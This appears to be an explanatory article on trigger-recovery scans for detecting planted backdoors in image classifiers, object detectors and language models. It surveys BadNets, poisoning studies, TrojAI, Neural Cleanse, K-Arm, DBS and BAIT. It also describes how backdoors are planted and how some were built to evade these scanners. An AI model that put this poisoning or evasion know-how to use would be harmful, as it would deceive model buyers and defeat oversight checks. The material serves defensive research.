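# Can trigger-recovery scans certify that a purchased AI model contains no planted backdoor?

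## What is a planted backdoor, and what would a certificate have to say?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a coloured patch in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt, a style of writing or a date. The behaviour it sets off, such as naming the wrong object or producing a particular text, is called the target behaviour. Without the trigger, the model works as its buyer expects.

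Training a large model is expensive, so many organisations buy, commission or download one that somebody else has trained. Before using the model, a buyer would like to know whether it contains a backdoor, and would ideally like a certificate that it does not. Trigger-recovery scans are a family of tests that try to reconstruct a backdoor's secret trigger from the model itself. Whether such a scan can support a certificate depends a good deal on what the certificate claims.

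### The stop sign and the sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the New York University paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers. The researchers started with an ordinary detector that had learned from 8,612 images to tell US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. They then trained versions of the same network on data that included stop signs with a small sticker, labeled "speed limit". Each version had a different sticker, roughly the size of a Post-it note.

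| Model | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The last column gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. To check that the effect held outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

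Language models can carry backdoors too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless research example in which a fixed sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, makes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft compares this sort of backdoor to a learned instruction to do something if a certain phrase appears. Microsoft distinguishes it from malware in a model file, which is code that runs when someone loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code, but this kind of backdoor consists only of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they look like any other weights.

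### Why an accuracy test does not find it

Gu and colleagues assume that the buyer keeps a set of test images the vendor never sees and accepts the model only if it reaches a minimum accuracy on them. The backdoored detectors would also meet any minimum that the clean detector comfortably exceeds, and the flower model scores slightly better than the clean one. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean network's.

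The test fails because it measures behaviour only on the inputs it contains, and these include no stickered stop signs unless the buyer has already guessed the trigger. Collecting more ordinary images is unlikely to help much. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* explains that an adversary needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, since otherwise the backdoor would go off during testing and raise suspicion. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is the US intelligence community's research agency.) The trigger need not look artificial. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

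The one visible symptom in the traffic-sign experiment was the bomb model's lower accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, 76.3% against 88.3% for the honest detector. A buyer who broke the results down by class might have noticed, but she would probably have concluded that the model was mediocre, because the lower accuracy alone does not indicate sabotage. The flower model's accuracy dropped much less.

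Adapting the model to a new job doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US detector and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a customer might. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A detector retrained the same way from a backdoor-free US model lost only 2.5 points when the sticker appeared. The backdoor's effect was much weaker than in the original model, but it survived the retraining.

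### Who could have planted it, and what the buyer can see

In the BadNets scenario, the vendor plants the backdoor. Whoever runs the training can alter the data, change the settings or write the weights by hand. An honest vendor can also deliver a backdoored model.

An employee might have planted the backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recount press reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Alternatively, the training data may have been poisoned before the vendor collected it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents reliably planted a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model useless when triggered, in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents did not. For the largest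 model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and a vendor that gathers text from the open web cannot check it closely enough to rule out such poisoning.

Someone could also alter the finished file in the vendor's storage or on its way to the customer. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a large repository of downloadable models. A cruder method is to download a popular model, tamper with it, and upload it again under a similar name.

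Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This result is only somewhat reassuring, because the reliability of those detectors is in doubt.

A buyer who has bought the model outright can inspect its weights, but one who rents it through an interface can only send inputs and read outputs. Either way, she probably has a few clean samples of the data that the model should handle. She usually has no training data, and she does not know the trigger.

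This position is why the US government began paying for research on finished models. In May 2019 the Army Research Office, in partnership with IARPA, invited proposals for a programme called TrojAI. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) explains why the obvious defences of securing the training data, cleaning it, and protecting the finished model from tampering fall short. Modern datasets can contain a billion items, too many for anyone to clean or monitor. Developers often build a new model by modifying a public one, and a backdoor can survive that. And the user may not have trained the model, but got it from a source that is "malicious, compromised or incompetent". The remaining option is to examine the model after the customer receives it.

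The programme's rules followed from this. Competing software would receive the model's architecture and weights, roughly what a paying customer might have, and would return a probability that the model contained a trojan. The plan allowed it 100 clean examples per class in the first stage and fewer later, possibly none for some classes. It could not look at training data or training logs, or simply check that the model exactly matched an original presumed to be untampered. The rules still allowed some uses of reference weights, meaning those of a trusted copy of the original model. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes a detection method that subtracts a reference model's weights before looking for signs of a trojan.

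### Counting a scan's mistakes

A trigger-recovery scan, known in the research literature as trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that reliably forces a suspicious output. If it finds, for example, a small patch that makes the model classify nearly every sign as a speed limit, it flags the model. Researchers developed the idea on image models, and *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes a scanner for language models.

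No scan can try every possible input. The Army Research Office excluded brute-force search from TrojAI and promised to make the space of triggers too large to search that way. Each scan therefore covers a trigger family, the set of triggers it can search, such as small patches or short strings of tokens.

A scan can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of backdoored models that it passes as clean, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags as backdoored. If a scan flags 80 of 100 backdoored models and 10 of 100 clean ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. A buyer who fears sabotage will care most about misses, but she needs both numbers, because a scan that flags every model misses nothing and is useless. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024)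 observe that almost all defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, which leaves their false alarm rates unmeasured.

Some false alarms point to real flaws that nobody planted. A clean model can pick up a trigger-like weakness by accident from its data, for instance by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. This is called a natural trojan, and an attacker might exploit it. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. Some of them came from models that were bad at telling two classes apart.

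Most scans produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. ROC-AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the scan gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

TrojAI originally used the log score instead. If a scan reports probability *p* that a model is backdoored, its penalty is −log *p* when the model is backdoored and −log(1 − *p*) when the model is clean. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.693, and the programme's goal for a balanced test was half that. The penalty grows without limit for confident wrong answers. According to Reese and colleagues, early detectors were often on the correct side of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities.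 Teams spent a lot of time adjusting those probabilities and learned to clip extreme values. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the scan ranks the models.

That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a buyer needs a verdict on one model. Suppose a scan scores nine out of every ten backdoored models above all the clean ones, and the tenth below all the clean ones. Its ROC-AUC is a high 0.9, but no threshold will catch the tenth model without also flagging every clean model. An adaptive adversary knows which scan the buyer will run and chooses the backdoor accordingly. If the tenth model escapes because its trigger lies outside the scan's family, such an adversary will try to supply models like it.

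### Three things that "certified clean" could mean

On the weakest reading, a certificate says that the scan found nothing in the model and gives the scan's measured miss and false alarm rates on a test collection of models. Those rates apply to the buyer's model only so far as it resembles the models in the collection. In TrojAI, the organisers told the teams before each round what kinds of trigger to expect, which a real adversary does not do. The plan for the first stage, for example, specified a polygon of one colour with at most twelve sides, covering between 2% and 25% of the object's surface.

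A bounded claim is stronger. It holds that no trigger of a stated kind exists in this particular model. For the traffic-sign detector, the claim might be that no single-colour polygon within those limits, wherever it sits on the sign, makes the model read more than 5% of stop signs as speed limits. (The 5% is illustrative, but the claim needs some such figure because any imperfect classifier misreads a few signs.) An unsuccessful search does not establish this, since it may have missed a trigger that exists. The claim needs a proof, or a check that covers every case. Even then, it would not rule out a trigger of another kind, such as a sticker with a flower on it.

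What most buyers would take "certified clean" to mean, I suspect, is the universal claim that the model contains no backdoor of any kind.

That claim covers far more than any list of trigger shapes. Gu and colleagues define a trigger as any property that some inputs have and others lack, so the certificate would have to rule out every such property an adversary might have chosen. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, states that no established procedure exists for certifying a downloaded model as free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues concede that "false negatives are always possible". Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every adversary, except where the data can take only a very small number of distinct values. They add that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios, so the two narrower claims remain possible.

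The later sections test the measured claim against triggers outside the family the scan searches, and the bounded and universal claims against theoretical limits.

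## How does a scan recover a trigger from an image model?

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the scan that most later scans for image models are based on. Newer tools perform much better, but they use the same basic procedure, and most of their changes fix particular weaknesses in it.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that, when pasted onto any image, makes the model assign the image to that class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. To make an honestly trained model read every traffic sign as a speed limit, a single fixed patch would have to be large, because it must outweigh all the shapes and colours that lead the model to other answers. In the backdoored detectors that Gu and colleagues trained, a patch the size of a Post-it was enough.

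### Searching for the smallest patch

The scanner needs the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. For each class it adjusts two grids, both the size of an image. The pattern *p* holds colours. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows through. A clean image *x* then becomes

*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

A pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0, takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1, and takes a blend of the two for values in between. The size of a mask is the sum of its entries (its L1 norm), so a fully opaque sticker of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

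For a candidate target class *t*, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ‖*m*‖₁

over the clean images, where *f* is the model. The first term is large when the model does not assign the altered images to class *t*. The second term penalises the size of the mask. Without it, the search could simply paste a whole speed-limit sign over every picture. The weight λ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

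The scanner solves this by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change to each entry of the mask and pattern would affect the total, adjusts every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. The mask allows fractional values so that these small adjustments are possible, even though a planted sticker is normally either present or absent at a given pixel.

The search can find a secret patch because common backdoors also respond partly to patches that are only roughly correct. If a backdoor responded only to the exact pixels that the attacker chose, an almost correct patch would do nothing and the search would have no gradient to follow. Reese and colleagues report that backdoored models often have a low change rate around inputs that carry the trigger, which means that the output changes slowly as the input moves away from them. A roughly correct patch therefore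 has some of the trigger's effect, and the search can improve it gradually. Researchers in the TrojAI programme then built backdoors that altered this low change rate. The backdoors still worked, but gradient-based scans no longer found them, so the property seems to be common in backdoors but not necessary for them to work.

The patches that Neural Cleanse recovers also suggest that backdoors are inexact. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They trained four by the BadNets method, with a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier project, with triggers designed to excite particular neurons.

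| Backdoored model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. All six recovered patches still had attack success rates above 97.5%. "Recovering the trigger" can thus mean finding a different, smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor. That is enough to raise an alarm, but a buyer can't assume that the attacker would use the recovered pattern.

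### When is a mask suspiciously small?

The search produces one mask for every class, in clean models as well as backdoored ones, so the scanner needs a rule for deciding when a mask is too small. Neural Cleanse compares each mask with the others from the same model. It takes the median of the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from that median, and then takes the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

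|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes followed a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 would give an estimate of the standard deviation. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. Medians work well here because a single tiny mask hardly changes them, whereas it would lower an average.

For example, a model with ten classes might have masks of sizes 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66 and 12. The median size is 61.5, and the median distance from it is 2.5, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 2.5, or about 3.7. The mask of size 12 lies 49.5 below the median, so its index is about 13.4, and the scanner flags the class.

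If the smallest mask measured 57 instead of 12, the median would still be 61.5 and the denominator 3.7, but the mask would be only 4.5 below the median. Its index would be about 1.2, so the model would pass. In this example, the scanner would flag only models whose smallest mask is below about 54.

The calculation doesn't depend on why a mask is small. The model passes even if the class at 57 contains a backdoor, and the scanner flags the class at 12 even if that class is clean but easy to reach. Neural Cleanse tests for an unusually small trigger, so a buyer who reads its verdict as "backdoor" or "no backdoor" is assuming that backdoors, and only backdoors, produce one.

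Part of that assumption is safe, because the planted trigger itself sends images to the target class, so the smallest patch that does so cannot be larger than the planted trigger. But the scan also needs this patch to be much smaller than the patches for the clean classes, and that depends on the attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid attention. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) are less sure, pointing out in *ABS* that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, when being conspicuous may no longer matter much.

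Wang and colleagues say that a class scoring above the threshold of 2 has a better than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this figure assumes a bell curve and applies to one class at a time. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes fall more than two standard deviations below the middle, so about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one such class. Real mask sizes evidently don't follow a bell curve that closely, since none of the clean models in the paper exceeded the threshold. In two of the backdoored models, however, the scanner flagged clean classes as well as the real target, 23 in the YouTube Face model and one in the model with the square trigger. Wang and colleagues regard this as harmless because those classes are easier to reach than the rest.

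### How far the first results carried

Neural Cleanse caught all six backdoored models, each with an index above 3, and passed all their clean counterparts. But six models is a small sample. A scan that missed 39% of such models would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

Wang and colleagues also tested how large a trigger their method could detect. They planted increasingly large white squares in the traffic-sign model, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target's mask was no longer unusual and the index fell below the threshold. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for the handwritten-digit model and 39% for the YouTube Face model. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a clean class requires a larger patch when the model has more classes.

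The rule also assumes that most classes are clean. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors, those classes were very hard to identify with the outlier test. The search still recovered the correct trigger for each, so someone who looked at the recovered patches might have noticed the backdoors.

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and got worse results. For one common architecture, it detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. It also detected fewer backdoors when it had fewer clean images. With all 50,000 training images, it detected about 67% of the backdoors whose triggers covered 6% of the image. With one image per class, which is all that some published models come with, it detected 20%. Wang and colleagues had detected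 triggers three times as large on handwritten digits, which also have ten classes, so the largest detectable trigger varies from model to model.

An example from Liu and colleagues suggests a reason for the misses. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to call any picture with a yellow rectangle an airplane, then ran the search for the airplane class repeatedly from different random starting points. The search found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a pattern that probably depicts a wing in the other 40%. Pasting a wing onto a picture of a frog can make even a model without a backdoor answer "airplane", and once the search has settled on the wing, small adjustments will not lead it to the rectangle. The resulting mask is about as large as those of the other classes, so the scanner passes the model.

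### Finding a compromised neuron first

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, examines individual neurons before it searches for a trigger. It runs clean images through the model, sets one neuron's activation to a range of values, and records how the class scores change. If increasing that activation strongly raises the score of the same class whatever the image shows, ABS marks the neuron as suspect. Some benign neurons also behave this way because they represent a strong feature, such as a wing. ABS therefore searches for a trigger that activates the suspect neuron, and flags the model only if that trigger consistently makes it classify images of other classes as the class whose score the neuron raises.

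Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than Wang and colleagues had used. With one clean image per class, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings and all of them in many. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown status and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

The method depends on the backdoor showing up in a single neuron. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this held for the attacks they studied and may not hold for others. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) later reported a comparison on models from the first four TrojAI rounds, in which ABS classified only 69% of the models correctly on average. In one model that it missed, the compromised neuron ranked 134th among the suspects, and ABS had searched for triggers only for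 the top ten. The two papers share several authors, including the first author of *ABS*, so the comparison is unlikely to be hostile.

### Dividing the search effort

Running time is the other reason to avoid searching every class to the end. On the YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. A full scan of the face models with 2,622 classes could take up to 17 days.

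These times assume that the trigger works on images of every class. A trigger may instead be class-specific, making the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, for example, without affecting other signs. To find such a trigger, the scanner has to search each pair of original and target classes separately. For a model with 1,000 classes, that means 999,000 searches instead of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues proposed a shortcut that runs every search for a few steps, keeps the classes with the smallest masks, and finishes the search only for those. It cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours and still caught the backdoor. Shen and colleagues found that on TrojAI models the shortcut often discards the target class. They sampled 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds and followed the target class through the search. After the first two passes, the target class had the smallest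 mask in only 60 to 70% of the models.

Their own scanner, K-Arm, is named after a standard problem in which a gambler must choose which slot machine's arm to pull next while still learning which machines pay. Here each arm is a possible target class, or a pair of classes. K-Arm gives every arm two rounds of search. After that, it usually gives the next round to the arm with the most promising mask, one that is already small or has been shrinking quickly. Three times in ten it picks an arm at random, so that arms whose masks shrink slowly at first get another chance. By the end, the true target had the smallest mask in about 90% of the sampled models.

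Shen and colleagues added two further steps:

- **Pre-screening.** A backdoored model tends to give its target class a slightly raised score even on clean images, probably because it learned to associate that class with pictures of everything else. K-Arm drops the classes that do not show this, which on one set of 1,000-class models left about 20 to search.
- **A symmetry check.** If cats and dogs look alike to a clean model, a small patch can turn cats into dogs, and another small patch can turn dogs into cats. A planted backdoor normally works in one direction only. K-Arm therefore searches both directions for a suspicious pair and discounts pairs for which both patches are small.

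The scanner's evaluation covered 3,231 TrojAI models that were either clean or had polygon-shaped triggers. The figures below are averages over the second to fourth rounds, where class-specific triggers made an exhaustive search computationally intensive.

| Scanner | Models judged correctly | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 9 hours |
| K-Arm, scheduling only | 79% | 30 minutes |
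| K-Arm with pre-screening | 78% | 2.3 minutes |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 89% | 4.6 minutes |

About half the models were backdoored, so 57% is not much better than chance. Neural Cleanse did worst even though its search was the most thorough. Shen and colleagues explain that it keeps refining the patches for clean classes too, and often ends up with natural features as small as a real trigger. The symmetry check, which deals with this problem, added 11 percentage points. Ex-Ray, another tool from the TrojAI programme, compares the internal features that a recovered patch activates with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. According to Reese and colleagues, adding it to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%.

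These models came from TrojAI's training sets, for which the answers were public, and Shen and colleagues tuned their settings on 40 of them, though K-Arm also came first or second in each of the four corresponding blind tests. The tuning matters because K-Arm compares the smallest mask with a fixed size instead of using Neural Cleanse's outlier rule. That size is 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A buyer with a different kind of model would need clean and backdoored models on which to set her own threshold.

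The time savings were largest on ImageNet. On seven backdoored and seven clean models, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours per model and judged 71% correctly, while K-Arm with pre-screening took under four minutes per model and judged all 14 correctly. ABS also judged all 14 correctly but took about 80 minutes per model. On a second set with class-specific backdoors, Neural Cleanse needed two weeks for one model, and Shen and colleagues could not complete the comparison.

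The pre-screening shortcut is also vulnerable to attack. When Shen and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 models to defeat it, K-Arm's detection accuracy dropped from 100% to 70%, and to 40% with a more aggressive version of the attack. The models' accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 80% to 71% and 66% respectively, so a buyer with a firm accuracy requirement might have rejected them for that reason alone.

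### A smoother search

K-Arm decides which classes to search but uses Neural Cleanse's search method. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that this search often stops at a patch much larger than the smallest possible one.

The search has trouble because it multiplies the mask by the pattern. If the mask is close to 0 at some pixel, changing the pattern's colour there barely changes the image, so the search gets little information about which colour would help. If the colour is wrong, strengthening the mask makes the result worse. The search has to get both right together and tends to get stuck, typically with a mask full of faint values that it can neither remove nor use well.

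Tao and colleagues replaced the mask with two adjustable quantities for each pixel, one for raising its value and one for lowering it. The penalty on each quantity follows an S-shaped curve, with long flat stretches at "no change" and "maximum change". Pixels can settle on either stretch, so most end up unaltered and a few change a lot.

Both methods searched a clean CIFAR-10 model for a patch that would make it classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's patch changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of the test images. The new method's patch changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%. For eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse's patches each changed more than 25,000 pixels, about half the image, and worked 42% of the time on average. The new method's patches changed between 432 and 822 pixels, worked 62% of the time on average, and took half as long to find.

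The improved search found very small natural trojans in these models, although nobody had planted anything in them. A better search helps a buyer by shrinking the patch for a backdoored class, but it also shrinks the patches for clean classes, and detection depends on the gap between them. This may be why accuracy rose by only 2%, from close to 90%, when Tao and colleagues built their method into K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models.

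In some cases the gap did widen. Tao and colleagues downloaded models for four datasets, all backdoored with a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.0 and 1.7 and flagged none of them. The new search gave indices between 2.2 and 3.2 and flagged them all. The models had apparently learned to respond to simple features that the warping produces, such as curly lines, which a small patch can imitate.

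### Object detectors and the ten-minute limit

A classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector draws boxes around the things in a scene and names each one, considering many more candidate boxes than it outputs. A scanner must therefore handle together the pair of classes, the patch's position, and the choice of boxes whose labels should change. The competition allowed ten minutes, but Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average to scan one detector.

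ODSCAN, from the Purdue University team that also developed ABS and K-Arm, cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first uses the clean images to choose a few pairs of classes that seem most likely to be involved. For each pair, it places a patch near an object and spends a few steps trying to change the label of every candidate box. It then concentrates on the boxes that have moved furthest towards the target class, updating the selection as it goes.

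The scan also restricts the patch to a polygon whose shape the search can adjust. Attackers can train a detector to respond only to a very specific patch, and a search that can spread faint changes over the whole picture will miss it. Restricting the search to patches is reasonable for detectors, since an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but could not easily recolour an entire street.

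Even then, natural trojans make it hard to tell whether a detector is backdoored. These accidental patches can reach attack success rates above 50% in clean detectors, while the patches that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often reach only 50 to 70%. Success rate alone cannot separate the two, so ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence in the affected boxes.

ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of the object detectors in a test on 304 clean and 290 backdoored models from two TrojAI rounds. Six scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%, and calling every model clean would have scored 51%.

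Restricting the search to one kind of trigger, as the polygon restriction does, can make a scan better at finding that kind and worse at finding others. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse and ABS on several types of trigger, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. On patches that work for every class, Neural Cleanse was right 88% of the time and ABS 93%. On class-specific patches, Neural Cleanse fell to 53% and ABS to 83%. ABS has a separate setting for triggers that recolour the whole photograph. This setting raised its accuracy on one such filter from 68% to 90%, but its accuracy on class-specific patches was only 58%, down from 83%.

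Cheng and colleagues, who were promoting a tool that builds scanners from captured examples of an attack, note that developers commonly get around this by scanning with one setting after another and flagging the model if any scan finds a working trigger. This takes longer, and it helps only if one of the settings suits the trigger. FeatureRE and UNICORN, two other scanners that Reese and colleagues describe, instead widen the search to cover triggers such as changes in image style.

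## How do scans work when the trigger is text?

Image scans find a patch by changing many pixels slightly and keeping the changes that help. This does not work directly on text, because there are no small steps from one word to another, such as from "river" to "invoice". Older text tools blend words together so that small changes become possible. Newer ones look for other traces that a backdoor leaves in the model instead of searching for the trigger directly.

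### Why gradient descent fails on words

Every token that a language model reads comes from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and works only with embeddings after that. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that gradient descent fails at this lookup. A scanner can calculate which small change to an embedding would help its search for a trigger, but the changed embedding almost never belongs to a real token, so nobody could type it.

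Trying every phrase is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases (50,000⁵), and a computer testing a million phrases per second would need roughly ten billion years to test them all. Each additional token multiplies the number of phrases by 50,000, and the buyer doesn't know how long the trigger is.

### Blending words together

PICCOLO and DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) are 2022 scanners from the Purdue team behind ABS and K-Arm. They were designed for text classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. The target behaviour in a text classifier is one of a few labels, so the scanner can test each label in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with image classes.

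In DBS, each unknown token of the trigger starts as a blend of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the widely used text model BERT. Every token *j* has an adjustable weight *w*ⱼ, and DBS converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(*w*ⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ/λ)

It then feeds the model the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. A slight change to one probability slightly changes the average, so gradient descent works again. The scanner searches for probabilities that make the model assign clean texts to the target label. If the search succeeds, nearly all the probability ends up on one token, and that token is part of a working trigger.

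The search can also end on an embedding that doesn't match any word. The model was trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is largely undefined. Shen and colleagues found that the search often settles on a blend of many tokens' embeddings, which forces the target label but corresponds to no phrase.

The temperature λ controls how concentrated the blend is. For example, three tokens with weights of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27% at a temperature of 5. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at 0.2 the first token has over 99%. A low temperature pushes the search towards real tokens, but it also makes the search more likely to get stuck on a token that doesn't work. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature, finds a blend that works, and continues from there at lower and lower temperatures. The true trigger works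 at every temperature, so in principle the search can gradually approach it.

DBS sometimes closes in on the wrong area. It can detect this, unlike searches in most optimisation problems, because the attacker trained the backdoor to work nearly every time. The true trigger must therefore give a very small loss, and a result with a larger loss must be wrong. When DBS reaches such a result, it randomises the search, and if that doesn't help, it goes back to a higher temperature. It flags the model if the best loss for any label falls below a threshold, which the user has to set using models already known to be clean or backdoored.

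PICCOLO uses the same kind of blend but builds it from whole words instead of word fragments, then tests the most likely words. Reese and colleagues report that it achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 others, about half of them backdoored. DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four earlier methods, by up to 12 percentage points over one and up to 43 over another.

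Natural trojans also occur in text. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", a word that pushes almost any review towards "positive". A scan that only looks for words that force a label would report it, although the model is right to respond to it. The proposed remedy is to exclude words naturally associated with the target, which requires some clean examples of every response an attacker might have chosen.

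### When the target is unknown too

PICCOLO and DBS can search for a trigger for each label in turn because a classifier has few labels. A chatbot's target behaviour can be any text, so there is no short list of labels to work through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, give the example of a model that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best". They calculate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length. A conventional scan would have to search for a trigger for each of them.

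The first approach was to search for the trigger and the target output together. If a candidate trigger is close to the real one, the model should start giving the same answer to every prompt, so the scanner can adjust the trigger until the answers agree on their first token. It then fixes that token and moves on to the next, but the trigger must still produce the first. Each further token adds another condition, and the gradients soon stop being useful.

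Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four search methods, including DBS, each ran for 1,000 steps and ended with a loss of around 4.5, far above the 0.1 that the real trigger and target give.

### Searching for the output instead

BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. This is possible because a language model is trained to predict each token from everything before it, including both the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer any triggered prompt with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", another example from the paper. The model learns that the trigger leads to this sentence, but it also learns that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you", because those words have no other continuation in its training data. If somebody writes the first few words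 into the model's answer, the model will tend to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

An image classifier has no such weakness, because its answer is a single label with no beginning from which to guess the rest.

Shen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model gives to the *t*-th token of the target after the previous ones, over all prompts, with or without a trigger. Then, approximately,

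*Q*(*t*) ≥ ε·α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε·α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, *m* is the number of tokens in the target, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The average probability of the full target on triggered examples is α, and that of the correct answer on clean examples is β.

The denominator has one term for each of two possible explanations for the words the model has written so far. Either the prompt contained the trigger, or it was clean and the answer happens to begin the same way. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the paper gives ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. For the second token of the target, the first term is about 0.0098 and the second about 0.0000013. Although only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the first explanation is over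 7,000 times more likely. The bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

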